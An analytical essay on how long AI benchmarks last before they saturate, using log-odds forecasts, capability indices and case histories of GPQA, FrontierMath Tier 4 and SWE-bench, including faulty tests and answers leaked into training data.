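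Measured to roughly this date, the lifetimes of HellaSwag, MMLU and GSM8K were about four years, two and a half years and two years, respectively. When several benchmarks saturate at the same time, the newer ones necessarily have shorter lifetimes, so this pattern alone is not evidence of a trend.

The next large advance came with reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, is the best-known early example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits Epoch AI's S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This gives each model a single capability number, which can be used to estimate the size of the advance. GPT-4 has 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 1.81, and o1 at its highest setting has 2.28.

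By these estimates, the best model improved by 0.21 units in the 15 months after GPT-4 and by 0.47 units in the next six months, a rate that rose from about 0.17 to 0.94 units a year. The estimates are somewhat uncertain, and choosing different models would change the ratio, but a more than fivefold increase is hard to attribute to these factors alone.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says that models saturated the easier question-answering and language tests around the time of GPT-4. He says reasoning models then saturated some mathematics tests that people had expected to be hard, and coding agents (models that write and run software over many steps) have since saturated programming tasks. His colleague Tom Adamczewski saw this last change while developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models saturated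 many of the tasks he wrote early in the project before Epoch AI had released the benchmark.

A benchmark can also remain unsaturated after one of these steps. Scores on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from the end of 2023, rose sharply with o1, but Burnham judges that the benchmark was not saturated until the winter of 2025.

### Evidence for a common factor

If general models raise all scores together, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on the others. Researchers test this with principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Psychologists use the same method on intelligence tests, where the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores.

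In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component explains 90% of the differences among 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH and GPQA Diamond. Part of this is because later models are better at almost everything, so Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on the deviations from those lines. The first component still explained 77%. A model that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others, and the correlation was highest between GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.90.

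The first number matters as much as the second for how long benchmarks last. A shared rise in scores over time makes several benchmarks saturate together, though it may complicate the question of whether AI has general intelligence.

The common factor is weaker in broader collections. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained about half the variance across benchmarks from 2023 or later, including tests of computer use, video and games. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have raised that figure. Its separate comparison of 17 benchmarks found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with a median of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI warns that few models have scores on both benchmarks in some pairs, and that a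 long span of release dates inflates the correlations.

Ho and colleagues tested the single scale more directly by checking how well a model's capability number predicts its score on each benchmark. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

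Studies disagree on how many factors explain benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to the changing mix of models and the narrow choice of benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single scale of difficulty is inadequate because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Krakauer thinks the common factor has weakened since 2024, as reasoning models pulled ahead on hard mathematics and science without a matching lead on recall. However, his newest group has only four models, and he says he cannot confirm a second factor statistically.

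The disagreement matters for benchmarks because, if there is a second factor, scores on some tests could lag behind a general advance. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who improves it raises all scores. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because developers invest in improving all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The second component in Epoch AI's data separates Claude models from the rest, as they are strong on long computer tasks and weaker on vision and mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

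A test of a skill that no developer has worked on would remain unsaturated after the next advance if models improve on many benchmarks at once only because developers work on many skills, but not if the gains come from a general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that such a test is hard to find because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on.

### Many short lifetimes, few events

The single scale shows how one release can end several benchmarks. Rearranging the S-shaped curve gives the capability a model needs to reach a score *s* on benchmark *b*:

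$$C^* = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

As before, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its steepness. Every benchmark whose *C*\* lies between the old best model and the new one reaches the score *s* on the day the new model comes out, whatever its age. Two invented benchmarks illustrate this with a threshold of 90%. Test A has a difficulty of 1.65 and a steepness of 4, and Test B has a difficulty of 1.85 and a steepness of 6. The capability numbers come from Ho and colleagues.

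| Model | Released | Capability | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 45% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 65% | 44% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 93% | 93% |

One model released in December 2024 could saturate both a test published alongside GPT-4 in March 2023 and a harder test published alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The first test would have lasted 21 months and the second six. A researcher comparing benchmarks from 2023 with those from 2024 would then see lifetimes fall by about 70%, entirely because the same release saturated both tests.

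Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with a steep curve, where a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, is likely to saturate quickly. Such a benchmark is the most likely to stop being useful in a single step.

A shared event also reduces how much a list of lifetimes can prove. Statisticians have a standard formula for *n* observations that all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another. For estimating an average, they are worth only

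$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve lifetimes with a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than four independent lifetimes, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth fewer than two. The true correlation between lifetimes is unknown. Epoch AI's figure of 0.73 cannot stand in for it, because it measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models.

The twelve benchmarks in the updated Dynabench chart can be grouped by what saturated them. Large networks trained on graphics processors saturated MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet between 2012 and 2017. Pretrained language models saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE between 2019 and the end of 2020. HellaSwag and MMLU followed in 2023, with GSM8K and HumanEval soon after. Grouped this way, the twelve benchmarks reflect about three events, and the nine newer ones account for only two of them.

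If benchmark lifetimes are really getting shorter, the time between these events should shrink too. Models saturated GLUE in June 2019, GPT-4 came 45 months later, and o1 came 21 months after that. If a benchmark is released at a random time and always saturates at the next event, it lasts half the gap on average, or about 22 months in the first period and 10 in the second. This fits the view that lifetimes are shrinking, but two gaps are weak evidence of a trend. Grouping saturations into these events is also rough, because SuperGLUE saturated between two of them and GPQA remained unsaturated after one.

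Progress may also be steadier than this account suggests. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models grew roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that pace, how long a benchmark lasts depends on how far its threshold is above the best model at release. If scoring 90% required a capability 1.1 units above that model, the benchmark would last about two years, or between 1.6 and 2.4 years across the confidence interval. Benchmark lifetimes would still be linked under steady growth, because any change in the pace would lengthen or shorten all of them.

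## Starting scores and headroom at release

If models improve at a steady pace, a benchmark that is harder for the best model at release should last longer. Designers usually judge difficulty by that model's first score. A test seems to have years left if the score is 5%, and seems nearly saturated if it is 60%, so some designers now aim for first scores close to zero.

### A forecast from the first score

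Statisticians often use log-odds to allow for the slow start and slow finish of a typical score curve, which a forecast must take into account. If a model gets a share *p* of the questions right, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of those odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2.

Suppose the best model's log-odds rise by the same amount *b* every year. The time from the first score to a chosen final score is then

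$$T = \frac{\text{logit}(\text{end}) - \text{logit}(\text{start})}{b}$$

This is Epoch AI's S-shaped curve with time added. The rate *b* is the steepness of the benchmark's curve multiplied by the yearly growth in model capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth at 0.55 units a year, so a benchmark with a steepness of 4 would have a *b* of 2.2. With a *b* of 2, the time to reach 90% is as follows.

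| First score | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 |
| 5% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 0.9 |

Under this model, a benchmark that starts at 5% lasts twice as long as one that starts at 40%. When starting scores are low, a benchmark with one-tenth the starting score of another lasts about 1.2 years longer.

The formula fails when the first score is zero, because it then predicts that the benchmark will never saturate. But a model that answers all 100 questions wrong could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

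Multiple-choice tests also need a correction, because a model can score well above zero by guessing. If a share *g* of blind guesses are right and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share it knows is

$$p = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

where *s* is the reported score. On a test with four choices, *g* is 25%, so a score of 39% corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out one wrong choice does better than a blind guesser.

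*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores have no natural units, which makes them unreliable for measuring how much AI has improved, though still useful for ranking models and marking milestones. The post's author reports having no real background in statistics, but the objection also applies to log-odds. If *b* is 2 on one benchmark and 1 on another, the first score is moving through its range twice as fast, but models have not necessarily improved twice as much at the first task. The speed is still enough for estimating how long a benchmark will last.

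### Rates on real benchmarks

The forecast is useful only if *b* is similar across benchmarks. Six benchmarks, four of them from earlier sections, allow a rough check.

GPQA's science questions have four choices each. GPT-4 scored 39% on them, according to the paper's summary, as quoted by the blogger Belshaw. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of academic subjects. The best score on it rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year, according to Stanford HAI.

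Tier 4 is the hardest of the four levels of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

| Benchmark | First score | Later score | Years between | Rise in log-odds | *b* per year |
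|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3%, 1998 | 99.77%, 2012 | 14 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| MMLU | 48.9%, September 2020 | 86.4%, March 2023 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 39%, November 2023 | 94.4%, March 2026 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10%, 2024 | 38.3%, 2025 | About 1 | 1.7 or more | 1.7 or more |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 1%, March 2023 | 91%, August 2025 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

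The MMLU and GPQA figures are corrected for guessing. Using GPT-3's 43.9% as the starting score for MMLU, instead of the best score at release, would raise *b* from 0.9 to 1.0.

The gap in log-odds between first score and saturation varied about sixfold across these benchmarks, while the rate of progress varied about seventyfold. The first score is therefore of little use for predicting how long a benchmark will last unless the rate is also known.

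In the extreme case, MNIST, scores took 14 years to come close to the human estimate even though the benchmark had only half a percentage point of headroom. Tier 4 had far more headroom and lasted 14 months. If Tier 4 scores had risen at MMLU's rate, reaching GPT-6 Astra's score would have taken more than seven years.

Among the five newer benchmarks, scores generally rose faster where the first score was lower, though OTIS Mock AIME started lower than Tier 4 and rose more slowly. Part of this pattern may come from timing. Later benchmarks tend to start lower because designers have learned to make them harder, and the models tested on them may also be improving faster. Five cases are too few to separate the two effects.

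Timing cannot explain everything, because scores on Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 rose at very different rates over overlapping periods. The comparison is imperfect because the periods overlap by only about half a year.

### How reliable the rates are

Log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, so a few questions can change *b* noticeably. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 43 problems in the corrected set, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means that it solved 42. If it had solved 41, its *b* would have been 5.1 instead of 5.7. The model later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A perfect score would make *b* infinite, so the formula works only for endpoints below 100%.

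The first Tier 4 score comes from the original 50 problems, which contained errors. According to Epoch AI announcements relayed in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting the errors raised scores but left the models' rankings broadly similar. Part of the rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore came from the corrections.

As an upper limit on this effect, if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were so faulty that a right answer counted as wrong, a score of 5% would be equivalent to 8.6% on a clean test, and *b* would fall from 5.7 to 5.2. The real effect was probably smaller, since many errors would not have changed how a right answer was scored. The 42% covers all four tiers, so the share in Tier 4 could be higher or lower. Either way, the corrections account for little of the gap between Tier 4 and the other benchmarks.

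GPQA's rate is uncertain for other reasons. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, while the 39% comes from the summary of the paper that introduced the whole benchmark. The most recent scores come from There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking that collects developers' self-reported results. Epoch AI found little exaggeration when it checked one such report. In its test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on the subset, compared with the 86.4% Google reported, a difference well within random error.

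The start date also affects *b*. GPT-4 came out eight months before GPQA, and counting from the model's release instead of the benchmark's would lower *b* from 1.7 to 1.3.

GPQA's rate also changed over time. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on Diamond, which implies a *b* of about 2.9 over the first 13 months. Over the next 15 months, the best score rose only to 94.4%, and *b* fell to about 0.7. A forecast based on the early rate would have put the 94.4% score in the spring of 2025, almost a year too soon. Some of the slowdown may reflect faulty questions, which hold scores down most near the ceiling.

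### Why a low first score can mislead

A low score shows that models fail most of the questions today, but not how much they would have to improve to answer them. Models can score 5% on two benchmarks for quite different reasons.

All of a benchmark's questions may require one ability that models lack. Scores then stay low until a model acquires it and rise sharply afterwards. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes what looks like an example, GraphWalks, which fills a model's input with a large amount of data and requires it to track many connections at once. Earlier models scored below 40%, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%. At a *b* of 2, that jump would have taken at least about eleven months, but it came with a single model.

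Scores on long tasks can jump in a similar way even when models aren't missing an ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and one mistake ruins the result. The share of tasks the model completes is *q*²⁰, which is 4% when *q* is 85%, 36% when *q* is 95%, and 82% when *q* is 99%. A benchmark of such tasks can start at 4% even though models already get most steps right. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, so their scores depend less on the number of steps than this calculation suggests.

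Low scores can also come from the way the test is run. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a task that leaves out a file path the grading program later expects, so the model has to guess it. The paper also warns that a model can fail badly if the test's prompts do not follow the format it was trained on. If such a fault loses four out of five otherwise correct answers, a model that could score 60% will score 12%. Fixing the fault would raise the model's log-odds by 2.4, the same gain as 14 months of progress at a *b* of 2.

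Designers often make a benchmark hard by trying the questions on a leading model and keeping only those it gets wrong. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42, a researcher who builds data sets, explains why the resulting score of zero is misleading. If the model gets 70% of the original questions right and designers keep the other 30%, it scores 0% on the new benchmark by construction. If models' mistakes were completely independent, an equally good model would score 70% on the new benchmark.

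Real models tend to fail on the same questions, as shash42 acknowledges, but even a small amount of chance matters. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions, of which 200 are beyond any current model and 800 are answered correctly by leading models 87.5% of the time. The test model misses all 200 hard questions and 100 of the others, and the designer keeps only those 300 for the new benchmark. An equally good model would get about 88 of the 100 right and score 29%. The benchmark would appear to have lost almost a third of its headroom although AI had not improved.

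### How the spread of difficulty affects lifetimes

A benchmark's questions can also be too similar in difficulty. Esposito and Zhang write that difficulty usually follows a skewed distribution, with a minority of very hard questions that stay unsolved for a long time and provide most of the information that distinguishes the best models. A benchmark without such a minority can go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved with a small gain in model ability.

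The effect can be estimated by giving each question its own S-shaped curve. Suppose every curve has a steepness *α*, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The average of all these curves is close to another S-shaped curve, with a lower steepness:

$$\alpha_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\alpha^2 s^2/8}}$$

The table uses an invented steepness of 8 for each question and Ho and colleagues' growth rate of 0.55 units a year. In every row, the best model starts at 5%.

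| Spread of difficulty, *s* | Steepness of the whole test | *b* per year | Years from 5% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally hard) | 8.0 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Three benchmarks with the same first score can have lifetimes that differ almost threefold. MMLU and Tier 4 fit the explanation that scores rise more slowly on tests with a wider spread of difficulty. MMLU mixes school-level and professional questions, and its scores rose slowly. Scores rose very fast on Tier 4, which contains only the hardest level of one collection. But nobody has published a comparison of the two tests' spread of difficulty on a common scale, so other differences between them could account for the gap.

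Designers could estimate the spread of question difficulty before release by testing a range of older and weaker models. If the weaker models solve some questions and the stronger ones solve more, the questions vary in difficulty. If every model scores zero, the spread is unknown.

### Why GPQA lasted about two years

Benchmarks with lower starting scores do not always last longer. GPQA started at 39%, or about 19% after correcting for guessing, and lasted longer than Tier 4, which started at about 5%.

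Greg Burnham of Epoch AI attributes GPQA's long life to the effort that went into making it. On Epoch AI's podcast, he says that several experts reviewed each question and that specialists tried questions from each other's fields, which showed, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions very hard. This process was slow and expensive.

The original results show that the review worked well. Non-experts scored 34%, only 9 points above blind guessing, while experts scored 65%. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting mistakes caused by the difficulty of the questions rather than disagreement about the answers. A high score therefore required both specialist knowledge and reasoning, so a model that improved at only one would still have missed many questions.

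The review probably also kept the number of faulty questions low. Leading models reached 94% on Diamond, so at most about 6% of its questions had answers they could not match. If a fifth of the questions had been faulty, scores would have bunched near 80%, and the benchmark would have stopped separating the best models much earlier.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, describes the Diamond subset as questions that expert validators answered correctly but few non-experts did. Because the subset favours questions that experts got right, experts scored 81.2% on it, compared with 65% in the original summary.

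How long GPQA lasted depends on the endpoint.

| Endpoint for GPQA | Event | Time since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline on Diamond (81.2%) | o3 scores 87.7%, late 2024 | About 13 months |
| Fixed score, 90% | Best score reaches 93% during 2025 | 14 to 25 months |
| Loss of separation | Five best models score between 93.6% and 94.4% by April 2026 | About 29 months at most |

In April 2026, fewer than two of the 198 questions separated the first- and fifth-ranked models. In May 2026, Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated". Burnham's figure of two years fits a date between the second and third endpoints. Measured by the time models took to reach the human baseline, GPQA lasted about a third as long as MMLU.

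Expert effort cannot fully explain GPQA's longevity. FrontierMath also relied on specialists, and the podcast's host mentions benchmarks that now cost millions of dollars to build, yet Tier 4 was saturated within 14 months. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, so its difficulty may be more varied than Tier 4's. It also came out about a year before models had strong reasoning skills. By the time Tier 4 was released, reasoning models already existed, and mathematics was one of their best subjects.

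### Designing benchmarks that start near zero

People who build benchmarks now commonly advise starting with low scores. *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests* (Konwinski, 2024) compares a good benchmark to a small program that checks whether a piece of software works. Programmers often write such a test first, watch it fail, and then write code until it passes. Konwinski wanted benchmarks for skills that AI lacked, such as long-term memory or knowing the limits of its own knowledge, so that failure would direct research towards them. His example was SWE-bench, on which the leading system solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024 and the second solved 3.8%.

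El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, considers a benchmark already dead if the best model scores 80% at launch, and thinks a good first score is between 0.1% and 10%. He also suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

Two tests on which every model scores zero can differ in difficulty, and the harder one will take longer to saturate. For example, on a 100-question test with a steepness of 8, the best model will probably score zero whether it is 0.8 or 1.6 units below the test's difficulty. If the best model improves by 0.55 units a year, it would reach 90% after about two years in the first case and nearly three and a half in the second. Designers who stop making a test harder as soon as models score zero may therefore get much less time before saturation than they expect.

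ProgramBench asks models to rebuild large programs, including the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite, from scratch and without internet access. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks* (2026), an interview with one of the benchmark's creators, every leading model scored 0% at launch, and GPT-5.5 solved its first task a week later. One solved task is far from saturation, but the best models were evidently closer to solving some of the tasks than their 0% scores suggested.

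Press (2026) also uses low first scores to answer a criticism of SWE-bench and ProgramBench. Critics object that models have probably seen the answers during training because both benchmarks draw on public data. Press replies that models would not have scored close to zero at first if they had memorised the answers. This is good evidence about the models available at launch, but later models could still have learned the answers.

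The main drawback of a very hard test is that it gives little information at first. If every model fails every question, the test cannot rank them. Scores near 0% lose precision just as scores near 100% do. At a score of 0.1%, the bottom of the recommended range, a test's ability to separate two similar models is about 6% of its maximum.

A lower starting score also does not lengthen the period in which a test is most useful. On the log-odds model, moving from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*b* years, whatever the first score was. That is 2.2 years at a *b* of 2, and about nine months at Tier 4's rate. Starting at 1% instead of 10% only adds a period of low scores beforehand. To lengthen the useful period, a designer has to make scores rise more slowly, for example by using questions with a wider range of difficulty.

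That waiting period can still be worthwhile, because the extra difficulty gives designers time to finish a test that models would otherwise saturate first. At Tier 4's rate, scores rise from 5% to 90% in about 11 months, so a test that took six months to build would lose more than half of that time before publication. Burnham recommends publishing a small sample of the hardest questions early and changing the project if models solve them. He also suggests manually trying a task with a coding agent before building a benchmark around it.

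Harder questions are also harder to check. Wei warns in *Successful language model evals* that researchers quickly give up on a test if they find that it has marked their model's correct answers as wrong. FrontierMath's 42% error rate suggests this risk is considerable when only a few specialists can verify the answers. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing useful questions will rise ever faster as models improve, because fewer people can write and check them. However, they assume this acceleration in their model and don't base it on measured benchmark costs.

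shash42 proposes a different target. Instead of making the score at launch as low as possible, designers should make it as low as possible after a serious attempt to raise it. They could improve the prompts, train a small model on similar questions, or ask a coding agent to look for shortcuts. GPQA's designers used this kind of pressure to find and remove flawed questions before publication. A score of 20% that survives such an attempt may be a better sign of a long life than a 2% that nobody has tried to improve. The extra work also helps to distinguish real difficulty from problems with prompts or tools.

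Epoch AI recommends looking for difficult tasks outside the usual benchmark format. Its newsletter describes the standard reasoning benchmark as text-only, easy to grade, within the reach of human experts, and made up of tasks that take people a few hours at most. Dropping any one of these features makes it possible to find tasks that are still hard for models. In one informal experiment, staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, although people could do the task in well under half an hour. The test was informative even though first scores were well above zero, because models solved some questions and missed others.

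FrontierMath: Open Problems takes the start-at-zero approach further. It consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. Human experts also score zero, so there is no human baseline for models to pass. Epoch AI treats each solved problem as a separate case study. The collection is hard to summarize with a single accuracy score, so it is less suited to ranking models.

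## Competition, research effort and training aimed at the test

Measured in log-odds, scores rose about six times as fast on FrontierMath Tier 4 as on MMLU. AI improved faster in the later period, but developers also now release models more often and put more work into the benchmarks that customers and journalists watch. Test questions and answers also leak into training data. The history of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, gives a rough idea of how much some of these factors matter.

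### More frequent releases

GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability scale for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on Epoch AI's figures. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, which lasted just over three months.

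Frequent releases shorten a benchmark's recorded life even if AI improves at the same pace, because a benchmark counts as saturated only once someone publishes a high enough score. Suppose developers' best models improve steadily, but the public sees the improvement only when a new leading model comes out. The delay between models passing a benchmark and the public record of it then averages half the time between leading models. That is six months if the leader changes once a year and three and a half weeks if it changes every seven weeks, a difference of about five months.

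Five months is probably too high, because GPT-4 was unusually strong and rivals needed a year to match it, however often they released models. The saving also happens only once, and even daily releases could shorten the interval by at most another three and a half weeks. The effect is large for a benchmark like Tier 4, which lasted 14 months, and negligible for one that lasted a decade.

More attempts also make a lucky high score more likely. Suppose ten equally good models have an 80% chance of solving each task on a 500-task benchmark. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the best of the ten would typically score about 83%. At a *b* of 2, the record would be about five weeks ahead of the models' real ability. The true effect is probably smaller, because real models solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so their scores vary less from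 run to run.

Competition has a more direct effect when saturation is defined as the point where a benchmark no longer separates the leading models, because rivals can then saturate it by catching up with the leader, even if the best score does not change.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

Developers decide which benchmark scores to include in a release announcement and how to run the tests. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that AI companies "love to list". He welcomes a new run of the current models by the benchmark's own team because the scores did not come from the companies.

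The way a developer runs a test can change the score. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and it averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI thinks the test settings explain the difference, but it could not trace the exact cause because scores are often published without the prompt and other settings. The ten-point gap equals about four months of progress on GPQA, after correcting for guessing. A record that uses developers' own scores can therefore date saturation several months earlier than independent tests would. Stanford HAI assumes in its annual report that company-reported results are accurate, although it also notes that some models did worse when outsiders tested them.

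A developer can also try several versions of a model and publish only the best result. In a 2025 analysis of the voting website Arena, summarised by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that its rankings become less reliable if companies can test or swap versions outside the public record. For example, if a company tries ten equally good versions and each rating has a random error of 10 points (an invented figure), the best one will look about 15 points better than it is. A gain of that size could reorder the four leading companies, which were within 25 points of one another in March 2026.

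Companies can also train a model to score well on a particular leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that extra training data in Arena's style improved results on tests derived from Arena. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards, and said it might have trained on test data. Meta disputed both claims.

### SWE-bench from 2% to withdrawal

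SWE-bench contains 2,294 real software problems from 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 code changes proposed on GitHub. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then automatically removed any that did not make at least one failing test pass.

A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests. The fix counts only if it makes the same failing tests pass as the original programmers' fix did, and the tests that passed before still pass. This method made it easy to collect realistic tasks, but nobody had checked each task to see whether the issue text contained enough information to pass the tests.

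Claude 2, the best of the models tested, solved 45 tasks, or 1.96%. The set-up kept the score low because the model could not explore the project or run code, and a simple keyword search chose which files it saw. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human programmers had edited, it solved 4.8%. When they also hid most of the code that the programmers had left alone, it solved 5.9%, three times the original score.

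Jimenez and colleagues also published 19,000 similar tasks from 37 other projects for training. They used about 10,000 of them to fine-tune CodeLlama, an open model that could not follow the instructions for edits across a whole project. When given the right files, the larger fine-tuned version solved 91 tasks, compared with 110 for Claude 2. The training projects did not overlap with the test projects, so the model learned to do this kind of task without seeing the test answers. Commercial developers can presumably do the same on a larger scale, with expert-written problems or practice environments modelled on a benchmark. How much they do this is unknown, because they publish little about their training data.

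Other teams got much higher scores by writing better scaffolds, the programs that let a model search files, edit code and try again. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a 300-task subset with an early scaffold and 28.3% with the best one. At a *b* of 2, that gain equals about 16 months of progress, with no change to the model.

In August 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. It hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each task, and discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. OpenAI then worked with SWE-bench's creators to select 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, a gain equal to about six months of progress at the same rate.

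OpenAI admits its review probably discarded some fair tasks. GPT-4o's scores imply that it could solve roughly 8% of the discarded tasks, assuming the 500 selected tasks were typical of those that passed the review. The discarded tasks were therefore much harder for GPT-4o than the others, but some were solvable.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
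| August 2024 | SWE-bench | Best system | 20% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Best reported | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Best reported | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose at a *b* of about 2 over the 20 months from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Stanford HAI puts the best model close to 100% of the human baseline in 2025, at most about 16 months after the benchmark's release. In February 2026, 18 months after release, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked answers, and it advised other developers to stop too.

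### Skill, leaked answers and faulty tests

Progress on Verified had slowed to six percentage points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Number | Share of the 500 |
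|---|---|---|
| Not audited, because o3 solved them consistently | 362 | 72.4% |
| Audited, no serious fault found | 56 | 11.2% |
| Tests require details that the issue does not mention | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check extra functions that the issue does not mention | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 1.4% |

In one faulty task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The true share may be higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks.

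A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was less than three points below that, so faulty tests could explain most of the slowdown.

To look for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew the human-written fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. All three reproduced the fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone, and its answer included the right line numbers. GPT-5 might have given away part of an answer in its questions, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI didn't publish the number of affected tasks, so the test shows that leakage happened but not how many points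 it added to scores.

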